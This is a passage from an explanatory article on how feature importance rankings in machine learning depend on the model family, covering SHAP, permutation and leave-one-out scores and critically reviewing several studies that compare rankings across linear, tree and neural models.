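# Model-dependence of feature importance: why linear, tree, kernel and neural models can rank the same inputs differently

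## What does it mean for a model to rank its inputs?

A feature importance score measures how much a model's predictions depend on one column of the data. Scientists, doctors and lenders use these scores to interpret trained models. Sorting the columns by score gives a ranking. This ranking can change with the kind of model, though people often treat it as a finding about the world. For example, a linear regression and a random forest trained on the same table may rank different columns highest, even when they are about equally accurate.

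In supervised prediction from a table, each row is a case, one column holds the outcome, and the other columns are the inputs. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (Mahdian, Ender and Pardy, 2026) uses a typical small table of 96 experiments in electrospinning, a process that draws a polymer solution into very thin fibres under high voltage. The four inputs are the concentration of the solution, the voltage, the flow rate and the distance from the tip to the collector, and the outcome is the mean diameter of the fibres. Training a model on such a table means finding a function $f$ whose prediction $f(x)$ is close to the outcome $y$, usually by making the average squared error $(y-f(x))^2$ small. A fair test of $f$ uses cases left out of training.

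### Five families of model

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs,

$$f(x)=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_px_p,$$

and training finds the coefficients $b_j$ with the smallest squared error. When a table has many inputs, or inputs that overlap, analysts usually add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\sum_j b_j^2$, which shrinks every coefficient and tends to divide an effect among inputs that carry the same information. The lasso adds $\lambda\sum_j |b_j|$, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so that those inputs drop out of the model. The elastic net uses both penalties. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression uses the same weighted sum to predict the log-odds of a yes.

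An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

$$f(x)=b_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

The effect of concentration on fibre diameter may now rise steeply and then level off, but its shape is the same at every voltage.

A decision tree divides the table in two at a threshold on one input (concentration above or below 9%, say), then divides each part again, and continues until it reaches small groups of cases, called leaves. The prediction for a new case is the average outcome in its leaf. Since each split involves a single input, the leaves are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the splits are called axis-aligned. Training is greedy, meaning that each step takes the split that reduces the error most at that step, without considering later splits. A single tree is usually a mediocre predictor, so practitioners combine many. A random forest averages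 hundreds of trees, each grown on a perturbed copy of the data, with only a few randomly chosen inputs available at each split. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain.

Kernel regression predicts from resemblance to the training cases $x^{(i)}$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x^{(i)}),\qquad k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

The kernel $k$ shown here is the most common one. It is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two distant ones. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The lengthscale $\ell_j$ is the distance along input $j$ over which the function can change noticeably, so if it is very long, the function is almost flat in that input. Support vector regression has the same form but a different training error, in which misses smaller than a set margin count as zero. As a result, many of the weights $\alpha_i$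 are zero.

A small fully connected neural network passes weighted sums of the inputs through a bent function $\sigma$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_k v_k\,\sigma\Big(a_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j\Big).$$

Larger networks stack two or three such layers. Each term in the sum over $k$, called a hidden unit, mixes all the inputs, so the network's dependence on any one input is spread over many weights and no single number in the network measures it. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps.

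### Inductive bias and interaction

A finite table never determines a function completely. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method produce one function rather than another that fits the data equally well. Suppose a table has one input and two cases, $y=0$ at $x=0$ and $y=1$ at $x=1$. A straight line fits both points exactly, and so do a tree that splits at 0.5 and a kernel model with lengthscale 1. At $x=3$ the line predicts 3, the tree predicts 1, and the kernel model predicts about 0.2, because its predictions return to zero away from the training cases. The table gives no reason to prefer any of these predictions. Two inputs that rise and fall together create a similar ambiguity, since a function can use either one, or a mixture, and fit about as well.

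An interaction is an effect of one input that depends on the value of another. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a small medical example that will serve for the rest of this section. Four kinds of patient are equally common: those with neither symptom, with fever only, with cough only, and with both. The risk score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Fever thus adds 80 points for a patient who coughs and nothing for a patient who does not. One can check for an interaction by computing

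$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{fever only})-f(\text{cough only})+f(\text{neither}),$$

which is 80 here and would be 0 for any additive model. The best linear fit to these patients is $-20+40\cdot\text{fever}+40\cdot\text{cough}$, and it misses every patient by exactly 20 points. A tree that splits on one symptom and then on the other fits them perfectly. Kernel models and neural networks can also represent interactions, though as smooth surfaces and not as boxes.

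### Five ways to score an input

In the table just described, fever and cough are interchangeable, so any reasonable importance score should treat them alike. Lundberg and colleagues add a second version in which cough adds a further 10 points to the risk score. The risk scores become 0 for neither symptom, 0 for fever only, 10 for cough only and 90 for both, so cough now matters more than fever.

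The oldest score is the standardised coefficient of a linear model, $b_j$ multiplied by the standard deviation of input $j$. The multiplication makes the score independent of the input's units. If age is measured in months instead of years, a coefficient of 12 becomes 1, but the standard deviation grows twelvefold, so the score stays the same. Fever and cough each have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the fit above gives both a score of 20. In the second table the coefficient of cough rises to 50 and its score to 25.

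Impurity gain measures the importance of inputs in tree models. Each split reduces the spread of outcomes within the groups, and an input's gain is the total reduction from all the splits that use it, across all the trees. For a numerical outcome, the spread is the variance; for a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the Gini impurity, which is zero when a group contains only one class. The risk scores in the first table have a variance of 1,200. In Lundberg and colleagues' tree, the first split is on fever and removes 400, and the later split on cough removes the remaining 800. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so their scores differ only because of their order in the tree.

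Permutation importance works for any model. One shuffles the values of one input among the cases, leaves the model as it is, and measures the rise in error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a comparison between the error after the switch and the original error,

$$\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}\quad\text{or}\quad e_{\text{switch}}(f)-e_{\text{orig}}(f).$$

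A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error. The tree in the fever example makes no errors before shuffling, so the ratio is undefined and only the difference in error can be used. Shuffling fever affects predictions only for patients who cough. Half of them get the wrong fever value, which puts their predictions off by 80 points and raises the average squared error over all patients from 0 to 1,600. Shuffling cough raises the error by the same amount.

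Leave-one-out importance requires a second training run. One removes the input, trains the model again on what is left, and again measures the rise in error:

$$\text{LOCO}_j=\text{error}(\text{model trained without input } j)-\text{error}(\text{model trained with all inputs}).$$

LOCO stands for leave-one-covariate-out, the method's name in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). A tree retrained without fever can do no better than predict 40 for every patient who coughs. The error rises to 800, half the permutation score, because the retrained model predicts a sensible average, while the original model makes confident predictions from shuffled, wrong values. Fisher and colleagues object that the comparison involves two different models and so cannot show how much either of them relies on the input. In their view, it measures how much the training algorithm relies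 on it.

SHAP values come from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to a single prediction. Begin with the average prediction, reveal the inputs of one case one at a time, and credit each input with the change that its arrival causes. Since the change depends on the order, average over all $p!$ orders:

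$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs revealed before $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$. For a patient with both symptoms, the prediction starts at the average of 20, rises to 40 with the first symptom and reaches 80 with the second. Each input adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, an average of 30. The two values of 30 add up to the 60-point difference between the average and the prediction, as SHAP values always do. When Lundberg and colleagues showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

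For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, with all means zero, where the SHAP values at the point $(1,1,1)$ are 1, 2 and 3. When inputs are correlated, $v(S)$ has more than one reasonable definition, because one can fill in the inputs outside $S$ with their correlations either broken or kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that these two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

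To rank inputs over a whole table, analysts average each input's absolute SHAP values over $n$ cases, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|\phi_j^{(i)}|$. This average is called global SHAP importance, and both symptoms score 20 on it. The formula doesn't include the outcome $y$, so it measures only how far an input moves the predictions, and an input can score high even if it makes them worse.

| Score | First table: fever | First table: cough | Second table: fever | Second table: cough |
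|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient (linear model) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Impurity gain (tree) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance (tree) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Leave-one-out importance (tree) | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1,025 |
| Global SHAP importance (tree) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Only impurity gain gives wrong results, and it does so in both tables. In the second table, cough has a stronger effect, which moves it to the top of the tree and lowers its gain from 800 to 625. Lundberg and colleagues call such a score inconsistent because an input's importance can fall when its influence on the predictions rises.

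Standardised coefficients and impurity gain are also limited in practice because each exists for only some model families. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, rank 11 inputs for heart disease by the Gini gain of a random forest and by the coefficients of a logistic regression. Both rankings place the slope of the ST segment (a part of the heart's electrical trace) and the type of chest pain high, but they differ further down. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the differences to how the two models encode relationships. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the model and the importance measure, so it cannot separate the two causes. Permutation importance, leave-one-out importance and SHAP values can each be used as the same measure across all the families.

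### Importance to the model and importance to the task

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "importance". An input can matter to a particular fitted model, meaning that the model's predictions get worse without it, or to the prediction task, meaning that no model could do as well without it.

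Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, which has variance 1, and the table also contains $x_2$, a near copy of $x_1$ with a correlation of 0.95. If a linear model has learned $f=x_1$, shuffling $x_1$ raises its squared error by 2. Removing $x_1$ and retraining, which measures leave-one-out importance, raises the error by only about 0.1 because $x_2$ takes over. Bladen and colleagues show that, for linear regression in general, permuting an input raises the squared error by $2b_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, regardless of the other inputs. Leave-one-out importance shrinks as the inputs become more alike and reaches zero when they coincide. The derivation assumes that the model has found the true coefficients, which is often impossible with real tables whose inputs are strongly correlated.

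The kind of importance to measure depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues contrast a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down with a biologist who studies why some leukaemia cells respond to a drug. The applicant needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses, because that model made the decision. The biologist wants to find the genes that carry information about the response, including any that a particular fitted model left out.

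*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines importance to the task through the best possible prediction from each set of inputs, with no fitted model involved. Statisticians call this intrinsic importance. A fitted model's score can differ from intrinsic importance for two reasons. The model may differ from the best possible predictor, either because its form is too rigid or because it had too few cases to learn from, and the score comes from a limited number of test cases.

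Even for a fixed data distribution, an input's importance depends on how importance is defined. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen take an outcome $Y=ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and add an input $Q$ that has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$ but does not affect the outcome. If importance is how much an input improves the prediction on its own, all three inputs score zero. If it is how much an input adds to the other two, the scores are $1-\rho^2$ for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$. The Shapley rule, applied to the reduction in error, gives $Q$ a small positive share, because $Q$ improves the prediction when $W$ is available and $Z$ is not. With $\rho=0.8$, the shares are about 0.61 for $W$, 0.29 for $Z$ and 0.11 for $Q$. These definitions agree only in special cases, such as additive relationships among independent inputs.

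### Measuring agreement between rankings

Scores from different models rarely share a scale, so comparisons usually keep only the order. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $j$, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two models rank four inputs and differ only in swapping the top two. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, and the correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$. Swapping the bottom two instead also gives 0.8, although the order of the two least useful inputs rarely matters.

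Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked inputs from each model. It is the number of inputs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, a ratio known as the Jaccard similarity. Two top-five lists with three inputs in common have an overlap of 3/7, or about 0.43.

Rank correlation and top-five overlap can suggest very different levels of agreement between the same models. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict from 47 inputs whether a shipment travels by air or by surface. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average overlap of their top five inputs was 0.44, and one pair of models had an overlap of 0.11, a single shared input. The correlations were high because all six models agreed that most of the 47 inputs barely matter.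 This problem is smaller in the study by Mahdian and colleagues, which has only four inputs and also reports how much each input's rank varies between models, showing which inputs they disagree on.

### Many good models for one table

Models from the same family can also rank inputs differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observed that a single class of models usually contains many with about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His simplest illustration is a linear regression that may use five of 30 inputs, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. An analyst normally reports the choice with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman gave three illustrative equations. Together they use 14 different inputs, and the only one that appears twice, input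 8, has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

He found the same with other models. Removing a random 2 to 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. He proposed averaging over many competing models as one remedy, since it made predictions steadier and more accurate.

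Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that when many different models are equally good, an analyst cannot tell which of them generated the data, so a good fit does not show that a model has captured nature's mechanism. Breiman's examples vary the training cases, the choice of inputs or the starting weights but keep the form of the model fixed. Switching to a different model family also changes the form, and with it the inductive bias that selects one good model from the many.

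## How much do different kinds of model disagree in practice?

Researchers measured this kind of disagreement on text before they measured it on tabular data. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) trained linear support vector machines, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network to recognise positive reviews and fake ones, then listed the words that mattered most to each model in each review. The linear models and boosted trees shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks under every importance measure used. SHAP produced lists that were more similar across models than those from the models' built-in scores. Two models did not always share more top words on reviews they classified the same way, though Lai and colleagues had expected them to.

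A table has far fewer columns than a review has possible words, so agreement between two models on how to rank the columns can mean less. At least four studies from 2026 compared models on tables, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to none.

### Agreement by chance

Mahdian and colleagues trained 21 models on 96 electrospinning experiments from *A new approach for optimization of electrospun nanofiber formation process* (2010). Each experiment used one of four levels for each of the four inputs, and the fibres were between about 200 and 350 nanometres thick. Most were linear, tree, kernel or neural models, and the rest included nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training cases. Mahdian and colleagues kept the settings at or near the defaults and ranked the inputs of every model by global SHAP importance.

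All 21 models ranked concentration first, which makes physical sense because a more concentrated solution is more viscous and its jet resists stretching. Across all four inputs, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. They also report a top-three agreement of 0.778, which matches the average share of one model's top three inputs that are also in another model's top three.

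Both numbers need a baseline. Suppose that every model puts concentration first and then orders the other three inputs by lottery. With four inputs, Spearman's formula reduces to $1-\sum_j d_j^2/10$, and concentration contributes nothing to the sum. For each of the other inputs, the squared difference between two random ranks averages 4/3, which makes 4 in total, so the expected correlation is $1-4/10=0.6$. For the top three, each model leaves out one of the three lesser inputs. Two models leave out the same one a third of the time, and their top threes are then identical; otherwise they share two inputs of three. The expected agreement is

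$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac79\approx 0.778.$$

The reported figures are therefore what one would see if the models agreed about concentration and about nothing else.

The average correlation between pairs of models is close to the lowest possible given that all 21 rank concentration first. Each model gives the other three inputs ranks 2, 3 and 4, so the average correlation depends only on each input's average rank. Its minimum, 0.58, occurs when all three average ranks are exactly 3. The actual averages were 2.905 for flow rate, 3.000 for voltage and 3.095 for the distance from tip to collector. Models that order these inputs at random and models that split into two opposed groups would both produce averages close to 3, so the correlation can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

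The spread of the ranks can. An input that lands on 2, 3 or 4 at random has ranks with a standard deviation of 0.816. Mahdian and colleagues report 0.921 for flow rate, 0.926 for voltage and 0.526 for distance. Together with the average ranks, these values fix how many of the 21 models put each input in each place:

| Input | Spread of ranks | Models ranking it 2nd | Models ranking it 3rd | Models ranking it 4th |
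|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 0.921 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Voltage | 0.926 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Distance | 0.526 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Any input, random order | 0.816 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Distance almost always ranks between flow rate and voltage. The counts are only consistent with seven to nine models ranking the three in the order flow rate, distance, voltage, and six to eight ranking them in the reverse order. The rank correlation is 1 between two models in the same group and 0.2 between two in different groups, so few pairs are close to the average of 0.584.

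If each model ranked the inputs at random, some input would come third in 15 or more of 21 models only about once in 800 tries. That calculation treats the models as independent, which they are not. Ridge regression with a light penalty is nearly the same model as plain linear regression, and several of the tree models are variants of boosting. But similar models would also be expected to give similar rankings if a model's form determines its ranking. Mahdian and colleagues found higher correlations within the tree family and lower ones between dissimilar families, particularly linear and neural models, so the split probably follows family lines at least in part.

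Mahdian and colleagues call distance moderately stable, which it is because both camps of models rank it in the middle. They also call voltage moderately reliable and warn about flow rate, although the two inputs swap ranks between the camps and voltage has the slightly larger spread. An engineer who trained one model from the first camp would adjust concentration and then flow rate, whereas an engineer with a model from the second camp would adjust voltage instead of flow rate.

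It is less clear how serious the disagreement is. If the three lesser inputs are nearly equal in importance, a small difference between models could reverse their order. The models also differed in accuracy. The tree ensembles explained close to 90% of the variance in fibre diameter on held-out cases, linear models did moderately well, and the neural networks did worst and varied most from one test set to the next. Mahdian and colleagues say the comparison is meaningful only if the models have comparable accuracy, and many of their models from different families do. But the rank statistics cover all 21 models, so some of the disagreement may be between models that fit well and models that do not.

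### Country or cargo

The freight study by Balfaqih and Arief deals with most of these problems. It covers 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health supplies. Four of the 47 inputs are numbers (quantity, value, unit price and weight), and the other 43 are yes-or-no columns for 38 destination countries and five product groups. Balfaqih and Arief trained logistic regression, three neural networks of increasing size, a random forest and a boosted tree model on 100 random splits of the data. Average test accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, compared with 75.8% for always predicting "air".

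The average top-five overlap of 0.44 is much higher than the 0.06 expected for two random lists of five from 47 inputs. The worst pair shares only one input, and random lists share at least one about 45% of the time. For that pair, knowing one model's top five would tell an analyst almost nothing about the other's.

The disagreement is hard to dismiss as noise. Balfaqih and Arief used the same SHAP algorithm for all six models and checked it against the exact formula for logistic regression. They also averaged each model's scores over 20 training runs before comparing models, which mostly cancels out the variation between runs. They then tested whether each model relies on the inputs ranked highest for it, and found that it does. Replacing a model's five highest-ranked inputs with their average values changed its predicted probability of air transport by 18.3 percentage points on average,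 against 4.7 points for five random inputs. Averages are unrealistic values for yes-or-no columns, such as whether a shipment goes to Nigeria, so they repeated the test with values drawn from the table and found a similar gap (19.3 points against 5.9).

In logistic regression and the two smaller networks, with two and eight hidden units, much of the importance went to the destination columns, led by Nigeria and Zambia, and to the product groups. In the largest network, with three layers of 64 units, and both tree models, it was concentrated in quantity, unit price, weight and value. The neural networks were split between the two patterns. A network with two hidden units can capture only limited nonlinearity and behaves much like a linear model, so what a model can represent seems to matter more here than its family.

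The models divide the same way on accuracy. Those that rely more on shipment attributes scored 85.0 to 86.8%, and those that rely more on countries scored 83.3 to 84.4%. The random forest beat every linear and neural model by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points, far more than chance differences between runs could explain. Balfaqih and Arief interpret the models as several similarly accurate descriptions with different operational implications. An explanation that fits the results about as well is that the shipment attributes contain information the simpler models cannot extract, so those models rely on the country instead. If so, using only the best available model would remove part of the disagreement. Some would remain, because the largest network is closer in accuracy to the small networks than to the trees (85.0%, 84.4% and 86.8%) but still ranks the features more like the trees do.

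The way the table encodes countries also affects the result. Destination is one fact about a shipment, but it takes up 38 columns, each with its own score. A tree model could depend heavily on destination as a whole without any single country reaching its top five. Adding up the country columns' scores would give a fairer comparison with weight or price, and might bring the two groups closer together.

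A second baseline is how much a model's ranking changes when it is retrained. Balfaqih and Arief compared the rankings from 20 runs of each model, with a new random split each time. The average overlap between the top five inputs of different runs was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and only 0.38 for a small neural network. The neural network's overlap with itself was lower than the average overlap between different models, although the comparisons between models used averaged rankings, which gave them an advantage. The models' order of stability was different when all 47 inputs were ranked. Logistic regression was then the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.917 between runs. The tree models reached only 0.76 to 0.79, because many inputs have almost no effect on them and swap places from run to run.

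### Twenty-four tables

Two tables are too few to show whether model families disagree in general. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) covers 24 public classification tables, with 4 to 856 inputs and 208 to 45,211 cases, from fields including medicine, lending, criminal justice and physics. Thackshanaramana trained five kinds of model on each table, using default settings and three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. Four kinds were tree models (a random forest and three versions of boosting, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and the fifth was a linear model, logistic regression. The tree models averaged 81.8 to 82.7% accuracy, and logistic regression averaged 79.2%.

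Thackshanaramana compared models' explanations of single cases, not their rankings for a whole table. He kept the test cases to which all five models gave the same label (about 68%), ranked the features in each case by each model's SHAP values, and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 tables. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. Thackshanaramana calls such a case an "Explanation Lottery", because the reasons a person receives depend on which model an institution happened to choose.

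One comparison used XGBoost and logistic regression to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. For 200 people to whom both models gave the same label, the top inputs were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. At least one of the top three inputs differed in 99.5% of these cases. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the main inputs for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. The two explanations may be more similar than they look, because the relationship column, which has values such as "husband" and "wife", often reveals a person's sex.

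Disagreement also varies from case to case. When the average correlation among four of the models was above 0.7 for a case, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana proposes treating a low average as a warning sign for unreliable explanations, but chose the cut-offs on the same tables that supplied these percentages, so these thresholds may work less well on other tables.

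The numbers are hard to interpret, despite the size of the study, because Thackshanaramana calls two models "prediction-equivalent" when they assign the same label. A model that puts the probability of a high income at 0.55 is equivalent in this sense to one that puts it at 0.98, even though their scores are very different and SHAP values divide up the score, not the label. If two models gave the same output for every combination of inputs, the SHAP formula would give them the same values. The study shows that agreement on the label doesn't guarantee agreement on the reasons, which is close to what Lai and colleagues had found in reviews. It does not show that models with the same probabilities disagree this much.

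Thackshanaramana also ranks inputs in an unusual way, by their signed SHAP values, so an input that strongly lowers the prediction comes last, below inputs that have no effect. The correlation then measures whether inputs push two models' predictions in the same direction as much as whether the same inputs are important to both. The lower correlation here (0.415) than for electrospinning (0.584) or freight (0.83 to 0.98) therefore doesn't show that the models disagreed more.

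One of the paper's examples is a defendant in COMPAS, a table of criminal records used to predict reoffending. From largest to smallest, the XGBoost weights are for prior convictions, age, charge degree, juvenile felonies and sex, and the logistic regression weights are for age, prior convictions, sex, charge degree and race. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two lists and classifies the case as low reliability, but the correlation calculated from the printed weights is about 0.7. The two models differ on the main reason, but by this measure they agree fairly well.

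The choice of SHAP algorithm creates a larger problem. The tree models used TreeSHAP, which computes the values from the structure of the trees, while logistic regression used KernelSHAP, which estimates them by sampling and can treat correlated inputs differently. Every comparison between a tree model and the linear model therefore changed both the model family and the algorithm, while comparisons between two tree models kept the algorithm the same. Thackshanaramana measured the algorithms' random error and found it small, but that check would not detect a systematic difference between them.

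A second experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. On five of the tables, Thackshanaramana replaced SHAP with LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple linear model and works the same way for every family. Agreement was 0.658 among tree models and 0.580 between tree models and logistic regression. That gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the headline 0.261, and this was the study's only comparison to use one method throughout. However, LIME may hide real differences because it describes every model in linear terms, and the experiment covered only five of the 24 tables. The freight study, which also used one algorithm throughout, found real differences between models, so the model family probably has some effect, but its size is uncertain.

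Thackshanaramana regards another experiment as the central result. On identical splits of 20 tables, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 in every case, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average of 0.369. This looks like proof that the family explains everything and training noise nothing. But by default XGBoost uses every row and every column for every tree, so a new seed has nothing to change. The two models are very probably the same model trained twice. Logistic regression has a single best solution and agrees with itself perfectly for the same reason. A fairer baseline is the agreement between different models from one family, and that is well short of perfect:

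| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

The three boosting methods agree with each other at a little over 0.7, but the random forest, also a tree model, agrees with them at only about 0.6. Agreement falls by about 0.12 from boosting to random forest and by about another 0.2 from random forest to logistic regression, a larger drop but of the same order. Averaging many separate trees seems to spread importance across more features than fitting trees one after another. The kind of training matters less among linear models. Six variants, with different penalties and definitions of error, agree with each other at 0.76 to 0.83 and with tree models at 0.39 to 0.47.

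Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem. If the true relationship contains at least one interaction, tree models agree with each other more than they agree with linear models, and the gap persists however much data they get. If the relationship is purely additive, Thackshanaramana says the gap is zero, because tree and linear models could then represent the same functions. This second claim is wrong because an additive relationship can contain curves, so the models can disagree without any interaction. If the outcome rises on both sides of some middle value, a tree follows the curve, while a linear model fits a flat line and gives the input no importance. Thackshanaramana also says that nearly every real table with correlated inputs meets the theorem's interaction condition, but two inputs can be strongly correlated and still have purely additive effects.

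The gap grew with the number of inputs. In tables with more than 50 inputs, agreement between tree models and logistic regression was only 0.287, which Thackshanaramana attributes to the greater number of possible interactions. Noise in the ranking of the least important inputs would produce the same pattern. One of the tables has 856 columns that count words in short documents, and most of them can have little effect on any one prediction. The order of hundreds of near-zero importance values is close to arbitrary, as retraining the tree models in the freight study showed.

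### Neural networks against the rest

Thackshanaramana added neural networks in a smaller comparison, with XGBoost and random forests for trees and logistic and ridge regression for linear models:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
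| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The correlation between linear and tree models is 0.525 here, 0.415 in the main study and 0.369 on identical splits, so it depends a good deal on which models and tables go into the average. Two neural networks correlate at 0.552, barely more than a network and a tree do, while two linear models correlate at 0.827. An analyst who knows only the model family can therefore predict most of what the explanation will look like for a linear model, but very little of it for a neural network.

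Thackshanaramana suggests that the random starting weights are the cause, as they were for Breiman's small networks, and admits that the theory about model families doesn't cover this. The suggestion fits the freight study, where a small network kept little of its top five from one run to the next. It also means that a comparison based on one trained network per table, as in the electrospinning study, can't separate the effect of the model family from the effect of the starting weights.

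Much more data does not remove the disagreement. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches* (Manoharan and Cleaver, 2026) compares XGBoost with nine neural networks on about 500,000 records of glitches, which are short bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors. The models sort the glitches into 24 classes using nine numerical inputs, such as duration, peak frequency and signal-to-noise ratio. After 100 tuning trials per model, XGBoost had the highest median score, and several networks came close.

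For each class of glitch, Manoharan and Cleaver ranked the nine inputs and correlated each network's ranking with XGBoost's. The median correlation was 0.72 for a network called NODE, 0.66 for an ordinary fully connected network, and between 0.32 and 0.43 for five networks with more elaborate designs. Most of these five use attention, a mechanism that weighs the inputs against each other case by case. The median was slightly negative for the last two networks, TabNet (−0.10) and DANet (−0.13). Two random orders of nine inputs have an average correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The rankings of TabNet and DANet are therefore essentially unrelated to XGBoost's, even though Manoharan and Cleaver elsewhere single out DANet as their best model.

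Part of the disagreement between XGBoost and the neural networks comes from how importance was measured. Manoharan and Cleaver used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and integrated gradients for the networks. Integrated gradients adds up how steeply the output changes with each input along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one, and it can order inputs differently from SHAP even on the same model. The attention-based networks, all scored with integrated gradients, agreed with each other at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, much better than with XGBoost.

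The change of measure is the same for all nine networks, though, so it does not easily explain why NODE follows XGBoost and DANet doesn't. The networks' designs may explain the difference. NODE stacks layers of soft decision trees, in which each split is a gradual transition instead of a sharp threshold, which gives it a bias close to XGBoost's. TabNet selects a few inputs at each of several steps and can select different ones for different cases, and Manoharan and Cleaver think a single overall ranking captures this badly. The ordinary network does not fit this explanation well, because it has no trees and still came second.

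## What do linear and additive models leave out of their rankings?

Training a linear or additive model finds the function of that form that best fits the data. If the true relationship has another form, the importance scores describe the approximation and leave out whatever it misses. These models are simple enough that one can calculate exactly what they miss.

### The nearest straight line

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, work out what linear regression estimates when the true relationship is not a straight line. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average outcome of all cases with inputs $x$. Given enough cases, the regression finds the weighted sum closest to $\mu$, and each outcome splits into three parts:

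$$y=\Big(b_0+\sum_j b_jx_j\Big)+\eta(x)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $\eta(x)$, the nonlinearity, is the gap between $\mu$ and the best weighted sum. The nonlinearity has zero correlation with every input, because otherwise different coefficients would fit better. An input that affects $\mu$ only through $\eta$ gets a coefficient of zero and comes last in any ranking based on the model.

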